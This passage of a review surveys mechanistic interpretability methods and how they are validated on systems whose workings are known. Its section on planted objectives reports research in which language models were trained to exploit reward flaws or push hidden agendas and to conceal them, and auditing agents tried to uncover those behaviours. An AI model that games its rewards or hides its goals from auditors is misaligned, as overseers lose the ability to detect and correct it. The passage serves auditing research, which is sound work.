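Requiring the mapping to be linear isn't precise enough either. The mapping that made the right-first algorithm fit was linear, since it only added and subtracted activations, but a rule allowing only rotations would have excluded it. A rotation can isolate the direction that represents y + z, but swapping along it produces only two-thirds of the required change, so the network outputs 10.7 instead of 13. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets another limit in its definition of a representation,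 allowing only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that many existing notions of causal abstraction are special cases of one general definition. This makes the rules easier to compare, but researchers still have to choose one, and they should do so before they see which algorithm it favours.

### Shorter explanations and new inputs

Another way to choose an explanation is to prefer the shortest one that is accurate enough. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) bases this preference on *minimum description length*, which measures the information needed to state an explanation and correct its errors. Because researchers know exactly what a network computes, they can set a limit on error and then look for the shortest explanation within it.

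Gauderis and colleagues also require the explanation to be faithful part by part, so that a reader can reconstruct what each component does and not only the final output. Their measure of length includes the mapping from components to human concepts, so a complicated non-linear mapping would make an explanation longer even if the algorithm itself were short. In the adding network, the left-first algorithm would probably give the shortest explanation because it needs only two neurons and no recoding.

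But the length of an explanation depends partly on what its reader already knows. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubted that one extra node justified dismissing a completely different explanation. Gauderis and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and they leave practical tools for automating the search to future work.

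A third remedy is to test the mapping on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues repeated the name task, testing the mapping on names that had not been used to train it. The non-linear mapping then failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. Rotations also scored reasonably well on the trained model. The mapping for the untrained model had evidently relied on the particular names used to train it.

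However, the names in the inputs have to be new, not just the texts. The earlier perfect scores also came from unseen texts, but those contained familiar names. Sutter and colleagues tried only one algorithm with new names, so their test separated a trained network from an untrained one but did not show whether new names also separate a correct algorithm from an incorrect one. In the experiment with the trained-in algorithms, the wrong algorithm passed on unseen inputs too.

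Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that questions about mappings are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. But the adding network shows that this approach can't always settle which explanation is right. Whatever numbers someone writes into the network's three neurons, the mapping translates them for the right-first algorithm, which then gives the same output as the network. No new input or intervention can therefore count against the algorithm, and only a limit on mappings or a preference for simplicity can exclude it.

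### Accepting more than one

Researchers may not need to choose a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same results. If people want an explanation only to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. On this view, researchers should say what an explanation is for before they ask whether it is correct.

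Some of the 85 XOR circuits may not conflict, since all 85 can compute XOR on their own. They conflict only if each is supposed to be the one mechanism the network uses, which is how Méloux and colleagues interpret such explanations.

How many of the explanations someone needs to know depends on their purpose. One circuit is enough to show how the network could compute XOR. But disabling that circuit may not stop the network from computing XOR, because the remaining neurons and connections may include another circuit that works.

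## Tests on systems whose workings are known

If several explanations fit a network equally well, researchers need another reason to trust the method that produced one of them. They can test the method on a system they already understand and see whether it gives the right answer. They can also test it on a system with nothing to find, such as a network with random weights, and see whether it still gives a positive result.

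Cognitive modellers have a similar check, called *model recovery*. They generate artificial data from one model, fit several models to the data, and see whether the model that generated the data fits best. In the fan effect example, the predictions of ACT-R's rule and the rule that adds the two delays differed by 64 milliseconds for a 3–3 sentence after one practice. A modeller could simulate many experiments with ACT-R's equations and pick the rule whose prediction is closer to each experiment's average time. If the averages have a standard error of 64 milliseconds, the modeller will pick ACT-R's rule only 69 per cent of the time. With a standard error of 16 milliseconds, the figure is 98 per cent. The check shows whether an experiment could distinguish the two rules, but not whether human memory follows either of them.

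### A microprocessor running video games

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two stored numbers, for example) and moves on to the next. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly, record all its activity and damage any part. They used the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviour".

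"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports the effects of removing single transistors from a simulated processor that ran three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each needed by only some of the games. These transistors form simple circuits such as adders, which aren't specific to any game, so a researcher would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because only Donkey Kong stopped without it.

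Other methods also found real patterns, but they didn't explain how the chip works or reveal that it executes a list of instructions. Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Granger causality, which Hake and colleagues used on brain scans, correctly showed that the chip's registers affect its accumulator (both are small stores for numbers), but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for reading or writing memory.

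A chip is very different from a brain, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from one to the other. Their experiment was also a hard test of the methods, because a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. They think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can come close to this by giving a network only addition problems. Jonas and Kording also thought that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could guess it. Builders of cognitive architectures try to make roughly such a guess, but Jonas and Kording considered the number of possible models of the brain "unbelievably large".

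Even if the methods had succeeded on the chip, they might still fail on a brain or a trained network. The chip's designers gave it separate parts with definite functions, and a brain or network may not divide up so neatly.

### Networks that contain a known algorithm

A tool called Tracr makes a closer test possible by translating a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. We know the resulting network follows the program, but most of its weights and activations are zero, and it never packs several features into the same neurons. A method that works on such a network could therefore fail on an ordinary one.

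Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more realistic networks to follow known programs. They assigned each variable of a program to a part of the network. During training, they swapped the states of these parts between inputs and rewarded the network when its output changed as the program's did. The network could still do some of the work in parts with no assigned variable, so they also swapped states in those parts and penalised any effect on the output. They built 86 small networks this way.

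Gupta and colleagues then checked how realistic the networks were by removing the parts that a circuit-finding method had rejected and measuring the loss of accuracy. On 11 tasks, their networks resembled ordinarily trained ones more closely than Tracr's did. But each network performs only one simple task.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets common standards for comparing methods. Nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary language models in its benchmark, so it measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces a model's behaviour. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 points in the whole model, by 3 in the circuit alone, and by 0 when every part of the model is disabled. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3/4. A method's score is roughly the average distance between faithfulness and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best.

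They also included one network with a known circuit. The score there is the probability that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table compares that network with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the task of working out which of two people received something:

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) |
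|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Measure each connection's effect exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Best fast approximation on the known circuit | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The exact method came first on GPT-2 but did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few examples, because it is slow, and that the effects of removing single connections may not predict the effect of removing several at once. A method can therefore find circuits that reproduce one model's behaviour and still miss the right connections in another. But the known-circuit test used only one network, and because the random ranking scored 0.44, small differences in this score probably mean little.

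The faithfulness score also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the network. They can set its activations to zero, to their averages or to values from another input, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that this choice can reverse the ranking of methods. MIB's second contest is to find where a network stores a variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved results in this contest. But Sutter and colleagues had shown that a flexible mapping can score well even on an untrained network, so the improvement may come partly from the mappings' flexibility. MIB's private test for the task with two people uses new names, which should expose some of this overfitting.

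Testing on a network whose workings are known can also reveal errors that comparing outputs would miss. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the transcoders used in circuit tracing on a toy network that computes with true and false values. The transcoders rewrote multi-step calculations as sums of one-step calculations, yet their explanations still matched the network's behaviour. This gives more reason to doubt the shortened chain of Copenhagen features, but a test on a toy network can't show how often the same error occurs in Claude.

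More test cases are hard to produce. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), researchers applied the same training procedure to 30 more programs and kept only the 8 networks that passed their check. They know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. A method that passes these benchmarks can find a circuit that researchers have confined to chosen parts of a network, but ordinary training may spread a computation over many parts or produce several copies of it.

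### Networks with nothing to find

Sparse autoencoders represent a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. To check a feature, researchers usually ask a language model to describe it from examples, and then test whether the description predicts where else the feature is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained original. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced every word of the input with fresh noise. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored higher than the random copies.

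A network with random weights still responds to each word in a consistent way, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on the word "Paris". The description "Paris" will be correct, although the network has learned nothing about Paris. A high score is therefore not evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate the networks. In later layers, features in the trained model responded to a wider variety of words, while features in the random copies still responded to only one or a few.

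In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of test. For the test with a known answer, they made artificial data from 3,200 features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of autoencoder accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

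They then trained autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 model while keeping each feature's direction close to a random starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. For changing a single fact without disturbing others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal autoencoders.

However, these directions were only partly random. They could move as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stayed at 0.8 or above, so they could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature in the data. When the researchers fixed the directions entirely, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal autoencoders. Learning the directions therefore helps, but an autoencoder can get a respectable score without it.

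*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance. The 2025 paper repeats the mistake on purpose with a randomly initialised language model and 300 sentences from film reviews, and finds activity that seems to track whether a review is positive.

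A statistical correction removes errors of this kind but leaves results like Heap's, which are far better than chance yet no better than those from a random network. The paper therefore recommends comparing every finding with suitable controls, such as networks with random weights, networks with one randomised block, or partly trained networks. It still calls the comparison with a random network "a low bar". A method passes if it gives a stronger result on the trained network, even if dozens of incompatible explanations fit that network equally well.

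### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its developers rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Investigators can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent audit 56 models instead. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and further training made it unlikely to admit to the behaviour.

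The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most useful tool raised this to 58 per cent by using another language model to write the openings of many texts, which the audited model then continued. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped less. For the type of model that was easiest to audit, they raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but for models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with them than without them.

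Some of the failures were the agent's fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems. A sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. On another model, which criticised laws regulating AI, autoencoder features raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 in 16 runs, but the tool for continuing texts raised them to 15. A more capable agent might make better use of the internal evidence.

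An investigator can win an auditing game using only the model's responses, without a mechanistic explanation, so success shows that the investigator can discover a planted objective but doesn't show that any proposed circuit is right. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that brief training for one behaviour leaves readable traces in a network, so objectives that arise on their own may be harder to find. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

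### Networks trained to be sparse

If artificial test cases are too unlike ordinary language models, researchers can train a language model that is easier to check. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a researcher can follow them.

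For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers *pruned* the model, disabling as many parts as they could without making it fail the task. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. In this circuit, one neuron detects the opening mark, another registers its type, and attention carries the type to the end of the text. In general, the circuits could still do their tasks when the researchers held the rest of the model at its average values, and the models did much worse when the researchers disabled only the circuits.

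Another circuit led to a more demanding test. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit estimates the depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If it works this way, long lists should cause errors. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the complete model started closing nested lists with a single bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is much better evidence than a small circuit that performs well, because the explanation predicted a failure on inputs that weren't used to find it.

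Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found reasons to distrust the pruning. Drori trained similar models and mostly confirmed that sparse ones have smaller circuits. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which it had to continue a phrase about a man with "is" and a phrase about a woman with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Learning the nonsense rule would not have helped the model in training, so pruning had probably assembled a new mechanism from the model's parts.

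Drori also pruned one model 100 times for the task of choosing "him" or "her" in sentences about a man and a woman. Of the 77 circuits that did well enough, many were nearly always wrong when both people had the same gender, although the complete model got 81 per cent of those sentences right. Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori also set disabled parts to zero, and thinks that setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits. This problem doesn't affect the test with long lists, because the complete model made the predicted mistake there.

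Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights without using tasks or pruning. They set one weight to zero, looked at where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters. For a rule to count as good, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover no more than 25 per cent.

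The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. On the text used to write them, 37 and 21 per cent of the non-zero weights in two sparse models had rules that passed, compared with 13 and 12 per cent in two ordinary models. In a stricter test on new text, the figures were 15 and 9.6 per cent for the sparse models and 1.5 and 0.4 per cent for the ordinary ones. Almost all the apparent successes in the ordinary models had depended on the text used to write the rules. Most of the weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule.

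Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They hope that sparse and ordinary models learn similar circuits, and the shared mistake on long lists is some evidence for this. They also trained sparse models together with *bridges*, which translate between the sparse model's activations and those of an existing ordinary model. When they changed how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. A similar experiment on line endings in code had a weaker effect.

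These are preliminary results on a four-layer model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. If so, small sparse models would be a poor guide to them.
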